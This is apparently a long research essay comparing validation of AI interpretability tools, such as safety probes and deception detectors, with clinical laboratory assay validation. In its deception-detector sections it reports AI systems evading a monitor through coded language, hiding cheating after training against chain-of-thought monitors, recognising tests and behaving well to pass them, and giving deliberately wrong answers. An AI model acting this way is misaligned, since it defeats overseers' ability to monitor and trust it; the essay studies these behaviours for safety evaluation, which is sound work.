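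Shire and Kim also found much smaller AUROC losses from LoRA than Duan did, with a median of about 0.009 against 0.037, and they don't explain the difference. The choice of layer may account for some of it. Duan's figure covers six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim's covers only the layer where each probe worked best before the update. At other layers, they found AUROC drops of up to 0.106 after the released updates.

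### Why the false-positive rate can move alone

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33. An update then turns every score *s* into 0.5 + 1.2*s*, so the harmless scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The old threshold is now only

(2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

standard deviations above the mean, and about 6.4% of harmless prompts exceed it.

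If the harmful prompts' scores change by the same formula, every prompt keeps its place in the ranking and AUROC doesn't change. Say the harmful scores started with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. AUROC stays at 0.98, but the share of harmful prompts above the threshold rises from 75% to 93%. The update has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the old model from 2.33 to 1.52. In all ten cells that failed closed, detection also rose with the false alarms.

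An update that shifts scores in the other direction makes the probe miss more positives. If each score becomes −0.5 + 0.9*s*, the false-positive rate falls to 0.08% and the detection rate to 44%, again with no change in AUROC.

The shift and the wider spread both contribute. In the first example, the shift alone would give a false-positive rate of 3.4% and the spread alone 2.6%. Shire and Kim tested this explanation on 63 Phase 2 cells, which included other layers. They rescaled the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. It was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 90% of cells. This figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the rate had barely changed in most cells. In the 22 cells where it had changed more, the method was that accurate in 77%, compared with 41% for the shift alone. The method also needs scores from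 the updated model, so it can explain a change in the rate but can't predict one.

A stricter threshold is more fragile in relative terms. With a 5% target, the same shift and spread would raise the false-alarm rate to 17%, or 3.4 times the target instead of 6.4 times. Accordingly, only five of the 18 cells failed closed at 5%. The 5% target would still add more false alarms in this example, 12 per 100 harmless prompts instead of about 5.

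General measures of how much a model has changed don't reliably predict how well a probe will work on the new version. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard index of similarity between activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. Tsatsos found that the angle of rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC either. His conclusion that base-model probes are reusable holds for ranking, but at their default threshold the probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Shire and Kim point out that the probes flagged more of these prompts on the reasoning models than on the base models.

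### Realigning activations or re-setting the threshold

The two main studies also seem to conflict on repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model and fitted a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations. Of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired them all. Duan's standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the actual recovery was much better. Probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations as a negative control.

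Shire and Kim also tried realignment in 27 cases, and it preserved the ranking. But the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they fitted the realignment matrix by ridge regression, and in 13 when they allowed only rotations and reflections.

These results are compatible because fitting the matrix keeps the average error over all activations small, while the false-positive rate depends on the highest 1% of harmless scores. If the realigned scores had the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.85 instead of 1, only 0.3% of harmless prompts would exceed the threshold, and the ranking would be no worse.

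The company can correct the false-positive rate by re-setting the threshold. It keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the original threshold, runs them through the new model and puts the threshold where 1% of their scores exceed it. This brought the average rate in the nine Phase 1 cells to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It works for the same reason that a laboratory could cancel the bias in its HbA1c method by setting its own decision limit. If an update has also damaged the ranking, the company would need to realign first and then set the threshold on the realigned scores.

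Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at its new threshold, compared with 40% before the update. The new threshold is also imprecise because, with 1,000 stored prompts, it depends on the ten highest scores. By chance, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was replaced by Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on the dataset used to set the threshold. But false positives more than doubled on a set of safe prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

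Live traffic is a risky substitute for stored prompts, because nobody knows how much of it is harmful. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold at the rank the old one had held among recent requests. This worked when 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, harmful prompts filled the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. Detection then fell to 20–23% on one dataset.

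Checking whether a threshold needs re-setting is fairly easy. Shire and Kim counted how many stored harmless prompts scored above the threshold before and after each update, at every layer they tested in Phase 1. This check detected 94% of the cases in which the share of other harmless prompts scoring above the threshold had doubled or halved, whereas a rule based on AUROC detected 2%. The check also correctly found no such change in 89% of the remaining cases.

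### Checking a new lot of reagent

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem when they open a new batch, or lot, of reagent. In *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe how a technician at a hospital in Nanjing started a new lot for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in November 2017 without checking it first. Readings for the two control materials fell by only 0.3% and 1.0%, but staff noticed that several patients' results didn't fit their symptoms or earlier tests.

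The laboratory then measured 20 patients' samples with both lots. The new lot's results were 34% higher on average, and ten samples differed by more than the permitted 12%. The error was worst at low concentrations. One patient's result went from 43.5 to 94.8 µmol/L, while most results above 400 hardly changed. The median for the 360 patients tested that day was 102 µmol/L, up from daily medians of 61 to 70 over the previous month. The laboratory caught the error before sending out the reports, and repeated the tests with the old lot.

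The two lots' readings on patients' samples had a correlation of 0.94. A laboratory that checked only whether the new lot ranked patients in roughly the right order might have accepted it, much as a probe whose false-positive rate has risen fifteenfold can pass an AUROC check. Chen and colleagues rejected the lot because their criteria also covered the size of the readings, including a 10% limit on the average difference between lots.

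The controls missed the shift because they were not commutable, meaning they didn't respond to the new reagent as patients' blood did. *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot-to-lot differences* therefore recommends comparing patients' samples at every change of lot, and adds that manufacturers may have tuned the controls they supply to read correctly with each new lot. The same problem could affect a probe. Shire and Kim's stored prompts came from public datasets, so for a company with its own users they may resemble control material more than patients' samples. Requests from the company's own past traffic would be a better choice, if someone had checked that they were harmless.

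In some ways the company's job is easier. Prompts don't spoil, so a company can keep thousands of them and run the same ones through every version, whereas Chen and colleagues tested their samples within four hours of collection. A laboratory's routine check may also involve very few samples. The Nanjing laboratory normally used five and accepted a lot if at least four were within the limit.

Laboratories have customary limits for judging a new reagent lot. According to *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change*, the general criteria are that controls stay within two standard deviations of the old target and that patients' results differ by less than 10%. Probes have no such limits. Shire and Kim's doubling is a reasonable way to describe their data, but a company would have to work out from its own use how many false alarms it can tolerate. A laboratory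 can also send back a bad lot, while a company that relies on someone else's model may have to accept the new version.

A method can need frequent adjustment and still be sound. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* reports on 88 changes of reagent lot. In 57 of them, the control readings moved by more than one standard deviation, so the laboratory had to set a new mean for its control chart. In 22, the readings moved by more than three standard deviations. The tests stayed in use because the laboratory re-measured after each change of lot.

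### Moving to a larger model

None of the updates above changed the length of the activation vector. A larger model usually has a longer one, so the old probe can't produce a score. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the vector has 1,152 entries in the 1-billion-parameter model and 5,376 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed "anchor" examples. With 300 anchors, each prompt gets 300 numbers in every model, and a probe trained on one model's numbers can score another's. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance.

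Results differed widely between tasks, which the average does not show. For probes that predicted the correct answer to exam questions, AUROC barely changed, from 0.962 on the original model to 0.959 after transfer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving 58% of the original margin over chance. Bakker and Louizos also found that transfer can fail even when a new probe would easily detect the property in the new model. A failed transfer therefore does not show that the property is missing.

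The other option is to train a new probe for each model size. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this for four Gemma 3 models, using answers the models gave when told to be honest or to lie. On ordinary test data, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight unusual styles, such as that of a pirate. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49 for 27 billion. Probes appeared to become less robust in larger models.

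Kumar blames narrow training data, because adding four of the styles to the training set raised AUROC on the other four to 0.98 in both the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models. But that experiment used a different layer of the largest model, where even the probe without the extra training data averaged 0.92 over the eight styles. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the apparent effect of size reflects how the probe was set up more than how large models represent lying.

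Kumar also concludes that different types of deception become more separate as models grow. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.85 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model, but only 0.22 in the largest model, where it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. But the average AUROC over all six pairings of training and test data was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, from the smallest model to the largest. This is weak evidence for a trend, because only the largest model differs much from the others.

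Some properties that probes are meant to detect may hardly exist in small models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters to see whether probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use by the models' activations. The best probe's AUROC was further from 0.5 (chance level) in larger models, and the paper describes the relationship as a power law.

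The evidence for that law is weak. It was fitted without the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and Gemma-3-27B was an outlier even among the models included. Measuring the distance from 0.5 also scores an AUROC of 0.3 the same as 0.7, although a probe at 0.3 mostly gets the order wrong. For one model, changing the chat format alone lowered the result substantially. Still, a very small model could plausibly have no representation of being tested, and a low AUROC could mean either that or a probe that doesn't work.

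Whether a larger model needs an entirely new validation depends on what the labels describe. If they describe the input, such as whether a prompt asks for help with making a weapon, they remain correct for any model. The developer still has to train a new probe and measure its performance, but can reuse the test prompts, the acceptance limits and the rest of the validation plan.

Labels that describe the model itself may not carry over to a new version. A larger model might recognise tests that a smaller one did not, or lie where the smaller one was mistaken. The smaller model's labels would then be wrong for the larger one, and the developer would have to redefine the measurand and collect new confirmed cases before training any probe. Labels can also become outdated when the model's size stays the same. If safety training changes which requests a model refuses, a probe meant to predict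 refusal needs new labels, even if its old ranking still holds.

### What a company can requalify after an update

For a probe on prompts, validation can mostly keep up with frequent model updates. After an update, a company can keep its statement of intended use, run its stored prompts through both versions, re-measure the false-positive rate and reset the threshold. If it has also stored labelled harmful prompts, it can re-measure AUROC and the detection rate, and retrain the probe if they have fallen too far. This is much less work than the original validation, but the company has to do it for every update, because no measure of similarity between versions has been shown to make skipping it safe.

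Stored prompts can't show how often a probe misses new kinds of harmful request, or whether the old prompts still resemble what users send. The objection to relying on stored prompts is much stronger for a probe meant to detect something about the model itself, because updating the model or scaling it up can make the stored labels wrong, and re-measuring the probe against those labels would not reveal the error.

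## Deception detectors: testing without confirmed positive cases

A deception detector should flag a model that is trying to mislead people, even if its visible behaviour shows no sign of this. The labels used to test it may be wrong even before any update, because someone has to decide which of a model's statements were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers can't yet decide this reliably enough to evaluate a detector.

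The deception detectors discussed here are meant to catch strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes models that are merely mistaken or that flatter their users. Developers can measure flattery in a model's replies and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver could behave well whenever someone was measuring its behavior.

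### Reflex or strategy

A stick insect deceives predators by looking like a twig, and it can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. It is responding to its situation, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Of the three, only a poker player's bluff is clearly strategic, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes.

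Language models produce many cases like the dog's. For example, researchers fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model gives false answers selectively, but it is probably producing a trained response to the name rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model that assesses loan applications is harder to classify. It summarises each application, and a second copy of the model decides from the summary. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was narrow, but they say finding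 out would take further investigation.

Changing the circumstances can help distinguish deception from habit. If the dog keeps whining in front of an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, that suggests a conditioned response. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of research on deception by language models, likewise advises evaluators to compare a model's behaviour under different incentives and degrees of oversight. In the loan case, a researcher could tell the model that the monitor is off. A model that had been hiding its reasons might then state them, while a habit would probably persist. This would be useful evidence, but labelling a single case this way would require a small research project.

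### Role-play or deception

Most chat models are trained to be honest, so researchers often get them to deceive by putting them in a story. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After something goes wrong there, the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but added stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt, but the model may have been writing a scene rather than trying to fool anyone.

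Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger and newer models mostly answered no, and they found prompts from real users much more plausible. When asked who would write a prompt like MASK's, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. These results are suggestive, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks.

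Another test, called Harm Pressure, doesn't give the model a character. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model gives a wrong answer to a question it normally answers correctly, it seems to be deceiving the user. However, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model that intended to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit it in the next sentence. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to reply with a single letter. They also consider that it may have intended to deceive but wasn't capable enough to leave out the explanation.

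Whether role-play should count depends partly on the intended use. A model that plays a dishonest trader while connected to a real brokerage account can do as much damage as one with dishonest aims of its own, so a company might want a detector to flag both. But success on role-play is not evidence that the detector would also work on a model trying to deceive its developers.

### A lie or a changed belief

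Researchers often establish what a model believes in one conversation and call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. This assumes the belief was the same in both conversations. Smith and colleagues tested the assumption by telling Gemini in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen.

To find out whether the model was pretending, Smith and colleagues told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. With MASK's characters, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. It rarely did so after a prompt stating that it was Qwen, but it did after a prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer would be false but honest.

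The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because permission to stop role-playing applies only to a model that treats its instructions as role-play. A model that took "you are Qwen" as an ordinary order from its developer could keep obeying it without believing it. Either way, the contradiction alone is weak evidence that the answer is a lie.

Deception by a language model is hard to confirm because people usually infer beliefs from actions and goals together. If a hungry dog walks past an open bag of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. Nobody is sure what goals a language model has, if any. In a plain conversation it also only produces text, so there is no separate action that could show whether it believes what it says.

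### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement. A model can also mislead people by omission, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* lists among the gaps in current research. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its answers, which would help with omissions if the questioner knew what to ask.

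Another source of labels is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for the models of late 2025, whose most sophisticated deception still relied on written reasoning. But these labels count every unwritten deception as honest. A detector that only recognised written plans would therefore get a perfect score, and the test would not show whether it could detect unwritten deception. In laboratory terms, written deception is a positive control that may not be commutable, meaning that a detector may respond to it differently than to the unwritten kind.

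Written reasoning may also stop being informative if developers penalise what they find in it. Unlike a blood sample, which does not change in response to the assay, a model may change when trained against a monitor. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites early evidence that models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor kept cheating at their tasks and hid it.

Researchers can also train model organisms, but teaching a model to lie may produce only another reflex. A subtler method is to train the model on invented documents until it holds a known false belief, then see whether it says something that contradicts the belief. The training works for some beliefs but fails for others, especially implausible ones. Researchers have to question the model to check whether the training worked, which brings back the original difficulty. If they have also trained the model to conceal the belief,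 questioning is no use. They could instead choose a belief that affects other behaviour. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice.

Studying models as they carry out realistic tasks is more promising. When an agent edits files and runs programs, its actions can contradict what it says, so researchers can sometimes catch it deceiving. But realistic tasks also offer more innocent explanations for any suspicious action, and in November 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings.

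Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could confirm it without known cases of strategic lying, and a company would need some confirmation before it delayed a release because of an alarm.

There may also be no common mechanism for the detector to generalise from. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, an earlier essay by Angelou and Smith, points out that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, while interpretability tools read its mechanisms. Deception might correspond to a single mechanism, as refusal seems to correspond to a single direction. But a chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without any component that represents it, because it chooses each move by a general search. If deception is like that, the missing-analyte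 objection holds even within a single model.

### What wrong labels do to the figures

Existing benchmarks contain labels that look wrong. In one MASK scenario, the model works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. When a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents, the model admits to a minor problem but invents reassuring details, saying that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional firm is dealing with them. MASK labelled this honest because its procedure checked only whether the model denied that the staff knew. Smith and colleagues disagreed with the label, as did an AI judge that read the whole transcript. Smith and colleagues add that such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how honest different models are overall.

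Agreement between raters does little to guard against wrong labels. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited another benchmark, DeceptionBench, which has a reported 97.1% agreement with human raters. They found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge the answer. Raters can agree closely even when the material doesn't settle the question, just as a laboratory's results can be precise but biased.

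Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 2,000 transcripts are deceptive. Of these, 40 are mislabelled as honest, while 180 of the 1,800 honest transcripts are mislabelled as deceptive because they contain role-play. Only 160 of the 340 transcripts labelled deceptive are then actually deceptive.

Detector A correctly flags 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. Among the 340 transcripts labelled deceptive, it flags 144 real cases and 9 of the role-plays, so its apparent sensitivity is 153/340, or 45%. Among the 1,660 labelled honest, it flags 117, for an apparent specificity of 93%.

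Detector B mainly responds to theatrical writing. It flags 90% of the role-plays, 40% of the truly deceptive transcripts and 5% of the rest.

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 95% | 45% | 93% |
| Detector B | 40% | 86.5% | 66% | 94% |

The worse detector scores higher on both measures because it makes the same mistake as the labels. Detector A's measured sensitivity falls much more than its specificity because deception is rare in this example. Even a modest labeling error rate among the many honest transcripts produces more false cases of deception than there are real ones.

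If the error rates of the labels are known, simple algebra can recover the truth for detector A. The labels catch 80% of real cases and wrongly include 10% of honest ones, so 340 labelled cases out of 2,000 imply 200 real ones. Let *s* be the detector's sensitivity and *p* its false-positive rate. It flags 270 transcripts in all, 153 of them labelled deceptive:

200*s* + 1,800*p* = 270

160*s* + 180*p* = 153

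The solution is *s* = 0.90 and *p* = 0.05, as it should be. The same calculation for detector B gives an impossible sensitivity of 138%, a sign that the detector and the labels don't err independently. If their errors overlapped less, the answer would still be wrong but would look reasonable.

### How medicine manages without a gold standard

Doctors often lack a gold standard, a reference test that makes no errors. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues corrected for the reference's errors when evaluating a test for precancerous cells in people with HIV. The reference was a biopsy, which earlier research had found to have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89% and its estimated specificity from 89% to 96%. In their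 simulations, the method failed when the test and the reference tended to err on the same patients. It could also give impossible results when fewer than 10% of people had the disease.

Nobody knows the error rates of deception labels. Researchers could estimate them by investigating a sample of transcripts thoroughly, which includes changing the circumstances to tell whether the model's behavior is a reflex or a strategy. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) identifies 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some participants receive the definitive test. The main danger is choosing the sample badly. If researchers investigate only the transcripts that the detector flags, they will never find the deceptive ones it missed.

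When no single test is good enough, doctors can combine several into a composite standard. *Evaluation of the recombinant protein Sh-TSP-2 for the serological diagnosis* concerns blood tests for a parasitic infection that microscopy often misses. The researchers counted patients as infected if microscopy or at least two of the three blood tests were positive. The blood tests under evaluation therefore helped define who was infected, which tends to make them look more accurate than they are. A composite for deception could combine a written plan, a later confession and an action that contradicts the model's words, as long as it left out the detector being tested. It would be fairly good at confirming cases, but it would miss a deceptive model that never wrote down a plan, confessed or acted against its words.

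Doctors also use panels of experts. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviews the methods these panels use. People who judge transcripts are this kind of panel. They can apply a definition more carefully than an automatic rule can, but they see only what the model wrote and did.

Another option is to follow patients over time. Latent tuberculosis is an infection without symptoms and has no gold-standard test, so researchers compare the available tests by how well they predict who later falls ill, as in *Comparing interferon-gamma release assays with tuberculin skin test for identifying latent tuberculosis*. But only 5–10% of infected people ever fall ill, so even if a test detected infection perfectly, at least nine in ten of its positive results would look like false alarms. Trajman, Steffen and Menzies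 (2013), in *Interferon-Gamma Release Assays versus Tuberculin Skin Testing*, conclude that the tests detect the infection accurately but predict illness poorly.

Follow-up of a model would have the same limitation, since a model prepared to deceive might never encounter a situation in which it would. Follow-up would otherwise be easier than in medicine, because researchers can run thousands of copies of a model from the same starting point and vary one condition at a time. They would still learn little from a model that recognised the tests and adjusted its behaviour.

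Latent-class models use no reference. They treat the true condition as unknown and estimate the accuracy of several tests at once from how often their results agree. If three tests with unrelated errors keep flagging the same people, those people are probably ill. But the 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reports that models with different assumptions about related errors can fit the same data well yet give different accuracy estimates. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* adds that all the tests must correspond to the same underlying disease state.

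That requirement makes latent-class models the riskiest of these methods for validating deception detectors. A probe, an AI judge and a chain-of-thought monitor might all respond to theatrical scenarios. Because they agree, the calculation would yield very high accuracy estimates, but for detecting role-play rather than deception.

### Probes that respond to something else

Researchers can often be more confident that a transcript is not deceptive than that it is, which makes false positives easier to study. Gupta and colleagues ran two published deception probes on text that resembles deception but misleads nobody. In some cases, the user had asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model spoke as a medieval peasant with a peasant's knowledge, or translated a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. The probes often had high false-positive rates on this text, so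 they evidently respond to falsehood or a deceptive tone at least as much as to any intention to mislead.

A probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored may have lacked what chemists call selectivity, like an arsenic test whose reading rises because of chloride. The probe's AUROC on its test data was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the researcher removed a single tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference. The researcher concluded that the probe had been tracking the wording of the prompt.

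This evidence comes from one author's forum post, and it doesn't settle whether the probe detected the tag or the model's belief that it was being monitored. The model could tell it was being monitored from the tag, so without the tag, a probe that detected the belief should also fall to chance. A better test would express the same information in different words. If the probe still worked, it would be responding to more than the tag. The original score of 1.00 fits both explanations, and many published probes come with little evidence beyond such a score.

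### Understanding the model or checking the result

Probes are easy to train, partly because researchers don't have to understand the model first. One objection is that this work is only postponed until validation. To label the test cases, researchers must know whether the model was really deceiving someone, which is what they hoped to learn from the probe. They also need to know how high the probe scores on honest models, which may differ from the suspect model in style and training. The objection is much weaker for a probe that detects jailbreaks, because people can usually judge those from the text.

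Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues the opposite. DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges tools by their measurable results on concrete tasks. The paper cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, but they could see that its behaviour had changed.

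This is a good argument for using the tool to find problems that ordinary tests miss, but it doesn't establish that 8% is the rate in real use. Google DeepMind itself counts ruling out side effects of such an intervention as a core difficulty, and warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and then miss strategic deception. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. A concrete task can replace understanding if everyone can see its result, but to test for silent deception, someone still has to choose a task that resembles it.

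Smith and colleagues propose one such task that needs no labels. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying helps, so each should win about half the time. One of them then gets the detector. Chance alone would give it about 200 wins in the next 400 games, with a standard deviation of 10, so 240 wins would be very unlikely to be luck. The detector might only have learned who has a reason to lie, such as the werewolves in the party game Werewolf, so it would have to work in other games too. It should also help more than reading the opponent's written reasoning does. Success would show that the detector is useful against opponents of that kind, but would not give its false-positive or true-positive rate.

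### What a deception detector can be tested for

A developer can state what the detector is for, measure how much its readings vary, and find its false-positive rate on text known to be innocent. Sarcasm, translation and role-play serve as the negative controls, and deception that the model states openly in its reasoning serves as a limited positive control. The developer can also measure how much the detector helps in a game.

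Nobody can yet measure how much silent strategic deception a detector misses, or choose a threshold that balances those misses against false alarms. A laboratory would want 50 positive specimens for a new yes/no test, and even that many confirmed cases of this deception are out of reach. Proficiency testing fails too, because its organisers wouldn't know the right answers either. Running the detector on more transcripts wouldn't help, since even a million yield no error rate if nobody learns which were deceptive.

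## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers who lack confirmed cases of an unwanted behaviour can train a model organism, a model with a known unwanted behaviour, and check whether a tool finds it. Whoever planted the behaviour can keep the answer from the people using the tool. Such blind audits are the most direct reply to the objection that interpretability tools only look good because their evaluators adjust them.

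### The best of twenty variants

An evaluator who can choose among five layers, two SAE dictionaries and two thresholds has 20 variants of what a paper may later describe as one tool. Varying the prompts or the measure of success adds more.

Suppose every variant has a true accuracy of 0.70, and a researcher tests each one on its own 100 independent items. By chance, the scores will scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of

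√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about

0.70 + 1.87 × 0.046 ≈ 0.79

A researcher who reports this score has made nothing up, but the tool's expected score on another 100 items is 0.70, which is 9 points lower.

Researchers more often test all the variants on the same items. An unusually easy test set then raises all 20 scores together, which gives no variant an advantage over the others. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is

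0.70 + 1.87 × 0.046 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, this is only 0.74. But researchers can't tell from comparing variants on a shared test set whether the whole set was too easy. Others may also keep using the set, and once they have tried 200 variants between them, the expected best score rises to 0.76, even if each paper mentions only a few.

Choosing between variants is still worthwhile if some really are better. Suppose their true accuracies vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top-scoring variant would then score about 0.83 but have a true accuracy of about 0.77. By choosing it, the researcher would gain 7 points over the average variant but overstate its accuracy by 6. Testing it on fresh items would remove the overstatement without losing the gain.

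### Seventeen assays and one limit

Clinical laboratories also adjust their methods and criteria as they work. *Issues on fit-for-purpose validation of a panel of ELISAs* (Brookes, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) describes how a laboratory in Manchester validated 17 antibody-based assays for proteins involved in the growth of blood vessels, which some cancer drugs are designed to block.

The laboratory measured three control samples for each assay 16 times each. The CV was always below 20%, so the laboratory set its acceptance limit at 20% either side of the mean. Each assay's controls then had to stay within that limit in two or three further runs, and 15 of the 17 assays passed.

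A limit chosen after seeing the data is easier to pass, but the laboratory judged the assays on new runs and two of them failed, so the test was still meaningful. Its weakness was that the 20% limit reflected how well the assays performed rather than how small a change doctors needed to detect, so the two tracks of validation were no longer separate.

The limit was also much stricter for some assays than for others. The controls for angiopoietin-1 had CVs of 2% to 3%, so a reading would have to be more than six standard deviations out to fail. For keratinocyte growth factor, the lowest control had a CV of 17.6%, which put the limit only 1.1 standard deviations away, and about a quarter of readings would exceed it by chance. That assay failed, but the one for interleukin-8 passed even though two of its controls had CVs above 16%. Some of the noisiest assays may therefore have passed or failed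 by chance.

Brookes and colleagues criticise their own procedure for relying on repeats within a few runs, because assays usually vary more from day to day than within a run. In future they would run four repeats on each of five separate assays, set a provisional limit at two standard deviations, and revise that limit until the estimate of the error settles, after which they would keep it fixed.

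This would fit each assay's noise better, but an assay with a CV of 30% would get a limit of 60% and could still pass. A laboratory therefore also needs a limit based on the smallest change that would matter for a patient.

### Tests that one laboratory builds and validates

A laboratory-developed test is a medical test used only in the laboratory that designed it. The same staff develop the test, validate it and use it on patients, much as an interpretability team develops, validates and uses its own tool.

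In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule to regulate these tests as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. The tests remain subject to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under CLIA, a laboratory must establish a new test's accuracy, precision and measuring range, among other things, before it reports patients' results. It does not have to show the FDA beforehand that the test helps patients.

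US law allows one laboratory to both build and validate a test, but requires outside checks. Inspectors review the laboratory's records, and for many common analytes it must take part in proficiency testing. If no scheme covers a test, the laboratory must verify the test's accuracy in another way at least twice a year, for example by exchanging samples with another laboratory. Interpretability teams have no comparable duty to submit their work to outside checks.

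### Locked methods, fixed criteria and outside samples

A method is locked when its developers have fixed everything that can affect the result before the evaluation begins. For a probe, this means the weights, the layer and the threshold. If a language model carries out the audit, the developers must also fix its version and instructions, the length of the investigation, and the prompt for any model that grades the answers. Locking a method doesn't undo earlier tuning, so the evaluation also needs items that weren't used for tuning.

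Researchers can set their criteria in advance by preregistration, depositing a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the measure of success and the result that would count as failure. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable. They don't discuss preregistration, but one of their examples shows why it would help.

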